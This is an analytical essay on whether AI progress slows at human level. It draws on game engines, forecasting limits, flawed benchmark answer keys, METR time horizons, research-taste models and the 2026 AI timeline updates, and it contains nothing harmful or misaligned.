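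Match results can still show that mistakes happened. Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, Stockfish made at least one losing mistake in each of the 28 games it lost to AlphaZero in 2017. The 72 draws may have contained no such mistakes, or mistakes by both sides that cancelled out.

A perfect chess player might not have a much higher rating than the best programs. If it won 10 of 100 games against one of them and drew the rest, it would score 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points. Organisers of computer chess tournaments often start games from unbalanced openings because the strongest programs would otherwise draw too often.

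Go under the usual rules has no draws, so with perfect play the same colour would win every game. Two perfect players who took each colour equally often would finish level. AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so if they split the colours evenly, at least ten games included a decisive mistake. KataGo has lost to an otherwise amateurish opponent, which shows that it plays imperfectly too. Programs also get stronger when they search for longer, which a perfect player would not. None of this evidence shows how far the programs are from perfect play.

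### Uncertainty that no one can remove

Suppose that, given everything anyone has measured, the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. We score a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, and no forecast can do better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.22. Someone who assumed that a perfect forecaster would score 0 would see a lot of room for improvement, but only 0.01 of that score is the forecaster's error.

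Better measurements change p and so lower the limit, but even large improvements can extend a forecast only a little. Sotala (2016) explains in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that small errors in the initial measurements of the weather grow over the period of a forecast. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown to 32 times their original size. The forecast is then useful for ten days. Halving the initial errors adds only two days, and making them a thousand times smaller adds about twenty.

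Researchers can sometimes measure the limit directly. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well language models plan AI experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Using the previous experiment's score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. To see how much of this error was due to chance, they reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with different random numbers, and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21. Models had closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21.

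The limit is much harder to find from human performance alone. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, which might mean either that the experts were bad at it or that nobody could do it. A later forecasting contest provided some evidence for questions about the next year or so. According to Sotala, the best participants made better predictions 300 days ahead than the others did 100 days ahead, so the others were well short of the limit, at least on those questions. Sotala argues more generally that prediction can have real limits without people being anywhere near them.

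### When human opinion is the right answer

For some tasks, human opinion determines the correct answer. A sentence means roughly what its readers take it to mean, so a system that disagreed with nearly all of them about its meaning would be wrong by definition. Cunningham gives content moderation as another example, because the correct decision is usually whatever most of the paid raters, or a senior employee, would decide.

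A machine can still beat people at such a task under some of his four standards for "superhuman". Suppose 100 people decide whether each of several hundred comments is an insult, and the majority's verdict counts as correct. The average person agrees with the majority 80% of the time and the best person 92% of the time. A program that agrees 97% of the time is superhuman by the weak and strong standards. It can at best tie the group's combined answer, which is right by definition. The same is true of the super-strong standard, because at least one person voted with the majority on every comment.

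If a senior employee's verdict counts as correct instead, that employee is by definition the best human and never makes a mistake. The strong standard is then out of reach too, except that an AI could tie with that employee.

This kind of scoring is easily applied to questions that do have an independent answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and counted a choice as right if it matched the preference of experienced researchers. They estimated that researchers agree with one another 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. Fable 5 is probably a worse judge than the researchers, since guessing would score 50%. But if the proposal researchers prefer is the better project in only 75% of pairs, a perfect judge would score 75% and look slightly worse than a typical researcher.

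### Andrew Ng's observation

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher known for his online courses, teaches that progress often slows after a system passes human level. He gives two main reasons. People are already close to the limit on many of the tasks they do naturally, such as recognising objects, so there is little room to improve. Developers also lose their best tools for improving the system, because people can no longer supply better labels than its own answers or work out why it made a mistake.

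Human performance also helps developers diagnose what is wrong with a program. Suppose a program mislabels 8% of the photographs it trained on and 10% of new ones. If people mislabel 1%, the program could have learned much more from its training photographs, and a larger network might help. If people mislabel 7.5%, the program has learned those photographs about as well as can be expected, and the developers should probably work on the gap between its error rates on old and new photographs. Once the program beats people, the developers can no longer use human error to tell which case they are in.

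Progress on ImageNet fits Ng's description. The best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 4.5% in 2015, slightly below the trained annotator's, and AI Impacts reports slower progress from then until 2020. Some slowing was unavoidable, because the rate had fallen by almost 24 points in five years and only 4.5 points remained. Even cutting the rate by the same proportion again would have meant reaching about 0.7%, which may be lower than the share of photographs with doubtful labels.

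A simple model on the blog Freedom to Tinker shows how progress can seem to slow even if a system keeps improving at a constant rate. Suppose people make mistakes on 8% of cases, a program's error rate halves every year, and whichever is more accurate does the work. The program prevents no mistakes until its error rate falls to 8%. In the next year it prevents 4 more mistakes per 100 cases, half of the 8 it could ever prevent. The following two years add 2 and then 1.

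Go contradicts Ng's observation but not his reasons for it. In DeepMind's ratings, the final 2017 version of AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Go left plenty of room to improve on human play, and AlphaGo Zero didn't need people to label positions or explain its mistakes. Ng's observation is therefore a reasonable guide for tasks where people supply the answers and already perform near the best possible level, but it gives little reason to expect a slowdown where a verifier supplies the answers and that level is still far away.

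### Answer keys with mistakes

A test can also make progress appear to stop when it hasn't. Suppose the answer key for a 100-question exam is wrong on 10 questions. A solver who answers every question correctly scores 90. A second solver gets only 85 of the 90 correctly keyed questions right, but gives the same wrong answer as the key on 8 of the faulty ones, and scores 93. The worse solver ranks higher, and nobody can tell this from the scores alone.

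Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found such mistakes when they tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems from their own research areas, often by changing a calculation in one of their recent papers so that nobody could look up the answer. One problem is to calculate how long a model black hole takes to reach a turning point in the information it gives off. This requires adapting published equations from five dimensions to four and solving them numerically. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less.

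OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in every such case. The original key would have understated Astra's ability and hidden that it was more accurate than the experts on those problems.

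The researchers conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations. That seems likely, but nobody took the test alongside Astra, and an expert under exam conditions might also have caught the errors. The rechecking began with disagreements, so it would have missed any mistakes that Astra and an expert shared. With 49 right answers out of 50, the test has almost no room left to show that a later model is better.

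Flawed answer keys are common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers that six existing physics tests had marked wrong. On three of the tests, which drew on public exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the question, the key or the grading program in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in the other 4. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same value written as √6P/18.

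Correcting such faults raised the scores a great deal, though some of the increases are hard to interpret. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on one set of physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The physicists had checked only questions that the model had failed in an earlier run. If it had scored nothing on the 86 questions they removed, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. A set of condensed matter problems provides better evidence, because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them, and used the same grading method before and after. The model's score on that set rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

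### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it turns this into a single number for each model. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time t. One simple curve of this kind is

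1 / (1 + t/h)

where h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 8 hours would then succeed at 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

For most tasks, t is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so a task nobody can do has no times to average. METR uses experts' estimates for some tasks that lack reliable times, but an estimate for something no one has ever done would be a guess. No one had proved the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude did, so proving it has no meaningful length in human hours. A model that could do many such things would get no credit for them on this scale.

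A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model is better than people. A model with a one-week horizon fails at about half of the week-long tasks. At least one person has completed each of these tasks, except those whose times were estimated.

The measure also has a lower practical ceiling, because METR has few tasks that are hard enough. Its January 2026 test had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and METR (2026) reported that they were not enough to put an upper bound on what the model could do. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%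 but affected older models less.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new version includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Longer tasks make it possible to measure higher levels of performance, but they also make the results depend more on estimates of how long people would take.

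### Comparisons with room above the best human

A test can show how far a system has surpassed people if it scores real results on a scale that continues past the best human score. Games do this, and *TasteVal* does it for one part of AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn designed eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, where the best achievable score is far above what experts reach. Models and 24 human experts worked on them under the same conditions, each with up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Participants described experiments and the same coding agent carried them out, to minimize the effect of programming skill.

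At least two experts tried each problem without AI help in planning, and the best attempt became the human baseline. This baseline resembles Cunningham's super-strong standard, although only a few people tried each problem.

To compare a model with that baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and find how soon the higher scorer reached it. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123.

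This ratio also has a ceiling, because once a model has passed the expert's final score, further improvement doesn't change the ratio. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare recent models with the experts indirectly, through an earlier model, Opus 5.0. If Opus 5.0 is 1.1 times as efficient as the experts and a new model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, the new model counts as 2.2 times as efficient as the experts. Elo ratings similarly use indirect comparisons to rate players who have never played each other.

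The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with no sign yet of slowing at the human level. However, the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months. How fast the models' lead over people seems to grow therefore depends heavily on whether we measure efficiency or quality.

The problems also suit models because they come with a quick and reliable score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems. The 0.54 figure is also probably too low, because the experts had known the scoring method. The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical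 runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. No submission from either the models or the experts included a component that was new to the literature.

A test can also measure performance above the human level by asking AI to beat published work. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such test, FrontierCS 2, from Berkeley. Its creators took 48 computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, and asked AI agents to write something better within five hours. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. However, the original researchers may not have aimed for the best possible performance, since a paper often needs only to show that an idea works.

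Models still fall short on work with many unstated requirements. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether a model's changes to an open-source program are good enough for its maintainers to accept. More than 20 experienced developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and the rest earn points for quality. At the launch in October, Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%.

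Some of the requirements, such as following a project's conventions, are matters of taste, but others determine whether the program works. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a related part, a careful developer will fix both. A model that fixes only the first leaves the program broken.

Cognition's results don't include scores for other human developers, so they can't show how far below human level the models are. A skilled programmer new to one of these projects would probably miss some of its unwritten rules too. The maintainers' criteria also define a full score, so a model that wrote better code than they do could score at most 100%, and it might lose points where they didn't recognize that its approach was better.

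## How do forecasters use these arguments?

Forecasters cite AlphaGo to argue that nothing stops AI at human level and that AI will pass that level quickly. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, though people often treat evidence that there is no ceiling as if it also settled the speed. A chess program that gained 5 Elo points a year, with no ceiling at human level, would need about four centuries to get from a beginner's rating of 800 to 2882, the highest rating any person has reached.

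Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that AI won't stop improving when it matches the most capable people. It considers separately when AI will reach that level, whether automated research will speed up progress, and whether progress will come in jumps.

DeepMind's plan gives three reasons for rejecting a ceiling at human level. First, AI is already superhuman at several tasks, including chess, where the best program's 2024 rating of 3643 gives it an expected score of 98.8% against a player with the best human rating. Second, AI systems are becoming more general, so they should become superhuman at more tasks. Third, its researchers looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at human level and found none.

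This is enough to reject a ceiling on AI in general. But the plan's examples are board games, a quiz show and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and learned from shapes that laboratories had measured. In all of them, the right answer depends on something other than human opinion, even if only a recorded fact. Someone could accept every example and still expect a ceiling in history or management. The argument from errors that everyone shares also gives a principled reason to expect a limit on some tasks.

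The three reasons don't address how fast AI will improve, which depends on how much each increase in resources adds to capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, better hardware multiplies it by 1.5, more investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, which gives about 11, rounded down to 10. If each tenfold increase raises capability by the same amount, three years of this growth raise it by three times that amount. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, three years multiply it by a thousand. The paper treats both outcomes, and anything in between, as possible.

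### The case for a plateau

A common argument against a slowdown near human level is that there is nothing special about human ability, so a system that approaches it rapidly should keep improving past it. This works for a chess program that improves by winning, but the human level is special for a language model that learns to predict human text. As its predictions improve, its answers should get closer to what people would write, and then mostly stop getting better. On this view, it is a mistake to extrapolate the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond human level.

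This doesn't have to stop progress permanently, because developers can add other kinds of training or build procedures around a model that let it plan and check its work. Someone who accepts the argument and expects these additions to work would forecast a slower transition, with perhaps several years of rapid change rather than the weeks others expect.

The venture capitalist Martin Casado has claimed more bluntly that human data caps what models can do. The forecaster Robert de Neufville took a milder view in 2025, writing that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He suspected they might be the wrong tool, because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge.

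De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that he changed his mind after models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its test. A month later, agents held five of the top ten places in a large forecasting tournament, including first. (De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents.)

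Parity between AI and the best human forecasters doesn't settle the question, because we would see it both if AI had plateaued at human level and if it were on its way past. Forecasting questions eventually have answers, so an agent can learn from outcomes as well as from people. If agents were still level with the best forecasters after a few more years of learning from outcomes, a plateau would look more likely, though the limit might be the uncertainty in the events themselves.

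The mathematical proofs of 2026 already contradict the plateau forecast, because the models behind them started from human text. The forecast may still hold for models that only imitate, since Allie, a chess network trained on human games, fell short of the strong players it copied. But developers stopped relying on imitation alone years ago, and hardly anyone at the frontier is building such models.

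A shortage of human text is another reason to expect a plateau, and people often confuse it with Casado's claim, which is about what the data contains rather than how much of it there is. A shortage could slow progress at any level, including one well below the best humans. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. They think that models may get past this limit by learning from simulations and from their own actions, though training today's models on their own output can make them worse.

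### Following AlphaGo's path

The opposite forecast is that language models will do what AlphaGo did, starting with imitation and then improving on their own. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, cites AlphaGo as a precedent for this. It concludes that human data seems to limit a system less than its design and the amount of computation it can use.

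It also argues that imitation could be enough in principle, using an example much like Cunningham's about Venus. A model that had to predict the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of Mars would do better if it found the law behind the planet's motion, which Brahe never worked out.

The example is sound, but the information in it came from the motion of Mars. A model that had to predict Brahe's political opinions might have no such law to find. The supplement itself says that language models were "not quite there yet", and cites studies in which models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

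AlphaGo is a good precedent for fields where a verifier can judge results, as the rules of Go do. Mathematics and much of programming are such fields, and progress in them since 2025 has closely followed the AlphaGo forecast. The forecast could still come true in law or history if skills learned on checkable problems carry over, but AlphaGo isn't evidence that they will, because it learned only Go.

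So forecasters disagree mostly about which tasks have a usable source of correction and how far skill at those tasks transfers to others, and AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol doesn't settle either question.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

Past programs provide some evidence of how quickly AI moves through the range of human performance. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human in chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020) and in Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Its estimate for ImageNet starts at the level of untrained people and ends at that of the better of two trained annotators.

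| Task | Entered the human range | Passed the top of it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, with a rating of about 800 | 2006, with a rating of 2902 | 49 |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| ImageNet | 2012, with 15.3% errors | 2015, with 4.5% errors | 3 |

The start dates are rough. The chess rating for 1957 comes from a chart whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find, and the early Go levels are informed guesses, partly by the author of a Go program. The end dates depend on definitions. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating, so AI Impacts used the year when a program's rating first passed the human record.

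Chess ratings show no sign of a plateau when programs reached the level of the best human, or of a sudden leap beyond it. Programs gained about 43 points a year on the way through the human range. From 2006 to 2020, after they had passed it, the top rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. The ratings come from different pools of players, so the small difference between the two rates means little.

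ImageNet had a fast crossing, but the range was much narrower. To estimate the untrained level, AI Impacts had five people try the task, and their median error rate was 19%. They were new to ImageNet's categories but had been recognising objects all their lives. The best of the five had an error rate of 11%, so the 2012 program would have lost to that person. ImageNet had a fast crossing and little headroom, while chess had a slow crossing and plenty of headroom, which is a good reason to forecast crossing speed and headroom separately.

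AlphaGo Zero's results seem completely different from those in the table. It went from playing random moves to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours. People sometimes cite this as evidence that AI will go from beginner to superhuman in days at other tasks.

But the 36 hours cover one training run, after people had developed the neural networks, search method and chips it needed. The 30 years include that development, so someone in 1990 who wanted to know when computers would beat the best Go players needed that figure. The 36 hours answered a narrower question, how long training would take once the program was written, which mattered to someone at DeepMind in 2017.

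A forecast for a new task needs to estimate both how long it will take to find a working method and how long training will take. If the method already works and only the training remains, days or months may be realistic, but the length of a training run is irrelevant if nobody knows what to reward. In an intermediate case, DeepMind took about two years to get from AlphaGo's first win over a professional to beating the top-ranked player.

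The two figures could also move closer together. If AI systems take over inventing methods, a field's progress will depend less on how fast people think, and research that would have taken thirty years might take much less time. But that is a forecast about automated research and needs its own evidence.

### Is a different move a worse move?

Forecasters also want to know how much room there is above human experts. Gavin Leech's *A ceiling for human expertise* tries to infer this from AlphaGo Zero. His argument goes roughly as follows:

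1. AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human.
2. It would choose a different move from a top professional about half the time.
3. So top professionals choose a suboptimal move at least half the time.
4. Go is an excellent game for people to learn, because it has few rules and quick, objective feedback.
5. So people should have mastered Go more completely than they have mastered more complex fields.
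6. So experts in those fields should make suboptimal decisions at least half the time.

The first flaw in this argument is the assumption that a different move is a suboptimal one. Suppose every position had two equally good moves, and two perfect players each picked one at random. They would disagree half the time without either making a mistake.

AlphaGo Zero's test results suggest that much of the disagreement is of this kind. Its network matched the professionals' moves 49.0% of the time, and the network that DeepMind trained to predict human moves matched them only 54.3% of the time. Since even that network differed from professionals in 46% of positions, superhuman strength can't explain most of AlphaGo Zero's 51% disagreement.

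The argument also treats two different players as one. AlphaGo Zero was far above human level when it searched, but DeepMind measured its agreement with human moves using the network alone. Even the final version of that network was only about as strong as a professional, so when it disagrees with a professional, we can't assume that the professional is wrong.

A reader, Luke, raised another problem in the comments. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, so it made cautious moves when it was ahead, whereas people may also want to enjoy the game or play with style. Leech accepted that players can have several goals, but doubted that this explained much when the stakes were high. He thought a bigger problem was that his own argument treated the moves in a game as independent. A move may be right as part of one plan and wrong as part of another, so a professional and a program could disagree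 on several moves in a row because of a single choice of plan.

Professionals make mistakes, or they wouldn't lose to AlphaGo Zero. To find out how many, we would have to use deep search to estimate how much each of their moves lowers the chance of winning, and allow for the program's own errors, because the percentage of matching moves doesn't measure mistakes.

The step from Go to other fields is even weaker. How often experts err depends on how many options they have and how much the options differ. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, while a doctor deciding whether a wrist needs an X-ray has two options. Leech's conclusion can hold for decisions like the doctor's only if experts do no better than guessing, which would also be wrong half the time.

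There is some truth to the idea that people learn less where feedback is poor, as with Philip Tetlock's political experts. But the size of this effect has to be measured in each field and can't be inferred from Go. Even a correct measurement would show only how far it is possible to outperform experts, not how soon AI will do so.

### Putting a scale on research judgement

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model uses such assumptions to forecast when AI will automate the coding at an AI company, then the research, and how quickly AI will improve after that.

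For the later stages it needs a scale of ability that continues past the best human. It uses "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7, which means roughly that each of that person's experiments is worth 3.7 of the median researcher's. If z is the number of standard deviations above the median, taste is

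T = 3.7^(z/3.1)

Each additional standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI moves up the scale by a fixed number of standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The modellers estimated that number from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures, so the estimate depends a good deal on crossing times like those for chess and ImageNet.

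The formula is the same above human level as below it. One of the model's milestones is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median one. If the best human is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, this AI is 9.3 above it, and its taste is 3.7 cubed, or about 51.

A reader of the model objected that nobody knows whether someone 9 standard deviations above the median would have research ideas 50 times better. The modellers replied that their full model caps research taste, so growth eventually slows, but that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. They had asked 12 people how much taste differs between researchers. In the median answer, taste grew about as fast per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top as from the middle to the top. The ratio of the two rates was 1.01 or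 0.95, depending on how many researchers they assumed there were, and an exact exponential would give 1. The modellers advised treating this result with great caution.

The survey offers some support for the curve within the human range, but hardly any beyond it. To see why, take an invented alternative that levels off at a taste of 20:

T′ = 20T / (19 + T)

This curve also gives the median researcher a taste of 1. At the 99.9th percentile it gives 3.3 and the exponential gives 3.7, a difference that 12 people's guesses could hardly detect. Its ratio on the survey's test is about 0.98, between the two survey results. But at 9.3 standard deviations it gives a taste of about 15, while the exponential gives 51. We can't use data about people to choose between the curves, because they differ substantially only beyond the human range.

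Direct measurements would be more useful. *TasteVal* compares AI with experts on a related skill, and the best model it tested is already somewhat better than the experts on short projects. If later models become much better than the experts, their results will show how the curve bends.

### A model without a ceiling can still slow down

The AI Futures Model is a good illustration of why the absence of a ceiling doesn't imply speed. Let S be the efficiency of AI software. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed and AI does all the research, the model's equation for the growth rate of S is, in simplified form,

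growth rate ∝ T / S^β

Here β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Better software also improves the AI's taste, so T grows in proportion to S^m. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β). If m is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, progress slows but never stops.

With the December model's median settings, progress from better taste alone slowed, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, five doublings would take about 7.4 years. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster. If each took 70% as long as the one before, as in the group's earlier model, five would take about 2.8 years.

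Neither case has a human ceiling. The difference comes from m and β, and AlphaGo provides very little evidence about either. Computing power also grows in the full model, so its overall forecasts are faster than this part alone would suggest.

### The updates of 2026

The group moved its forecasts earlier three times in the following year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's date changed partly because of new measurements and partly because he lowered his threshold after a new model impressed him. He had required an AI that completes 80% of tasks that take people three years, and now required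 one that completes 80% of tasks that take them one year.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method. They assumed that AI was making the company's coders some number of times faster, and that the excess over 1 was doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of 5 months, and a requirement of 20 times for the Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

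5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and leads to May 2028. The result is sensitive to the starting value. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 times as something like a lower bound on the current speed-up. With that value, the same sum takes about 44 months and leads to the spring of 2030.

The November update was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

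All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Despite the name, the AI only has to match the best human researchers, to the point where a company would rather rely on it than on a team of them. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the same METR report as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year.

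This is serious evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The dates are less certain because they depend heavily on an estimate for one company, and that estimate has a wide range. If we take 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, a doubling becomes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The low and high ends of METR's range give 1.2 and 2.4.

One of the new forecasts uses only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and its median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. But the model that produced those simulations gave the estimate a very low probability. If the model was wrong about something basic, the few runs that matched may also be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues explored several explanations for the inaccurate forecast without reaching a strong conclusion. They also used simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates in the second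 half of 2027 or in 2028, so the general picture doesn't depend on this one method.

The update provides little information about what happens above human level. In the typical simulation that fits METR's estimate, AI's research taste in September 2026 matched that of a median researcher. The forecast for higher levels of taste, up to and beyond the best human's, still comes from the curve.

### A forecast that needs no superhuman AI

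Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023, is based entirely on imitation. They asked how much computation it would take to train a model whose writing an expert couldn't tell from a human's over the length of a scientific paper.

A language model's prediction error has two parts. One is the unpredictability of human text, which remains even for a perfect predictor. The other is the excess due to the model's own wrong probabilities. This excess, d, is also the average amount of evidence that each token (a word or part of a word) of human text gives an ideal judge that a person wrote it and not the model. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about

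ln(100) / d

tokens. If d is 0.001, that is about 4,600 tokens, or several pages.

Researchers have measured how the excess falls as computation grows. One well-known scaling law has it roughly halving each time computation increases a hundredfold. A model with a hundred times as much computation can therefore pass for human over a text twice as long. Passing for human over a text ten times as long takes more than four million times as much computation.

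Barnett and Besiroglu then assume that a model which is indistinguishable from a scientist for long enough can do the scientist's work. On this assumption, matching people is sufficient for automating their work, but it isn't necessary, because a model might do excellent research in a style that is recognisably a machine's. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) therefore describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound on the computation needed, conditional on scaling laws continuing to hold.

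The Direct Approach would still hold even if the demonstration limit were completely true. A perfect imitator of scientists might never beat the best of them, but a company could run many copies of it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. AI could therefore transform the economy even if it plateaued at human level.

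The assumption that a model is competent if its work is indistinguishable from a human expert's is doubtful for experimental science. A model could write a paper with invented measurements, and a judge who saw only the text might be unable to tell without repeating the experiment. The model would then pass the test without having discovered anything. The assumption is safer for mathematics, where the paper contains the whole argument.

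Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the method with trends in computing and algorithms. It concludes that, if the trends continue, AI will probably have dramatic effects on science and economic growth within several decades. Epoch AI warns that this isn't the authors' overall view of when such AI will arrive.

### Why did forecasters expect too little?

If many forecasters believed in a human ceiling, we might expect them to have underestimated AI progress, and recently most of them did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

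Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, expected faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before then.

The largest forecasting error was about unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but AI did so less than two years after the survey.

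Other evidence is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly good. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated scores by about 13 points on a computer-use test and by 20 on a cybersecurity test. These forecasts were short-range, so small errors about the trend had less time to add up. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too conservative by early March.

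Todd attributes most of his errors to how he extrapolated trends, rather than to anything about human ability. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often predicted a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the shape of the curves. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another 2 points each time will predict 10% after three more steps, whereas steady doubling would give 32%.

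In Todd's data, forecasters underestimated progress even where a human ceiling would not have limited it. Their forecasts were too low for FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, for software tasks that take people a few hours, and for the revenue of AI companies. Belief in a human ceiling should lead to reasonable forecasts for tasks below the best human's level and much too low ones for tasks above it, so something else must explain much of the error.

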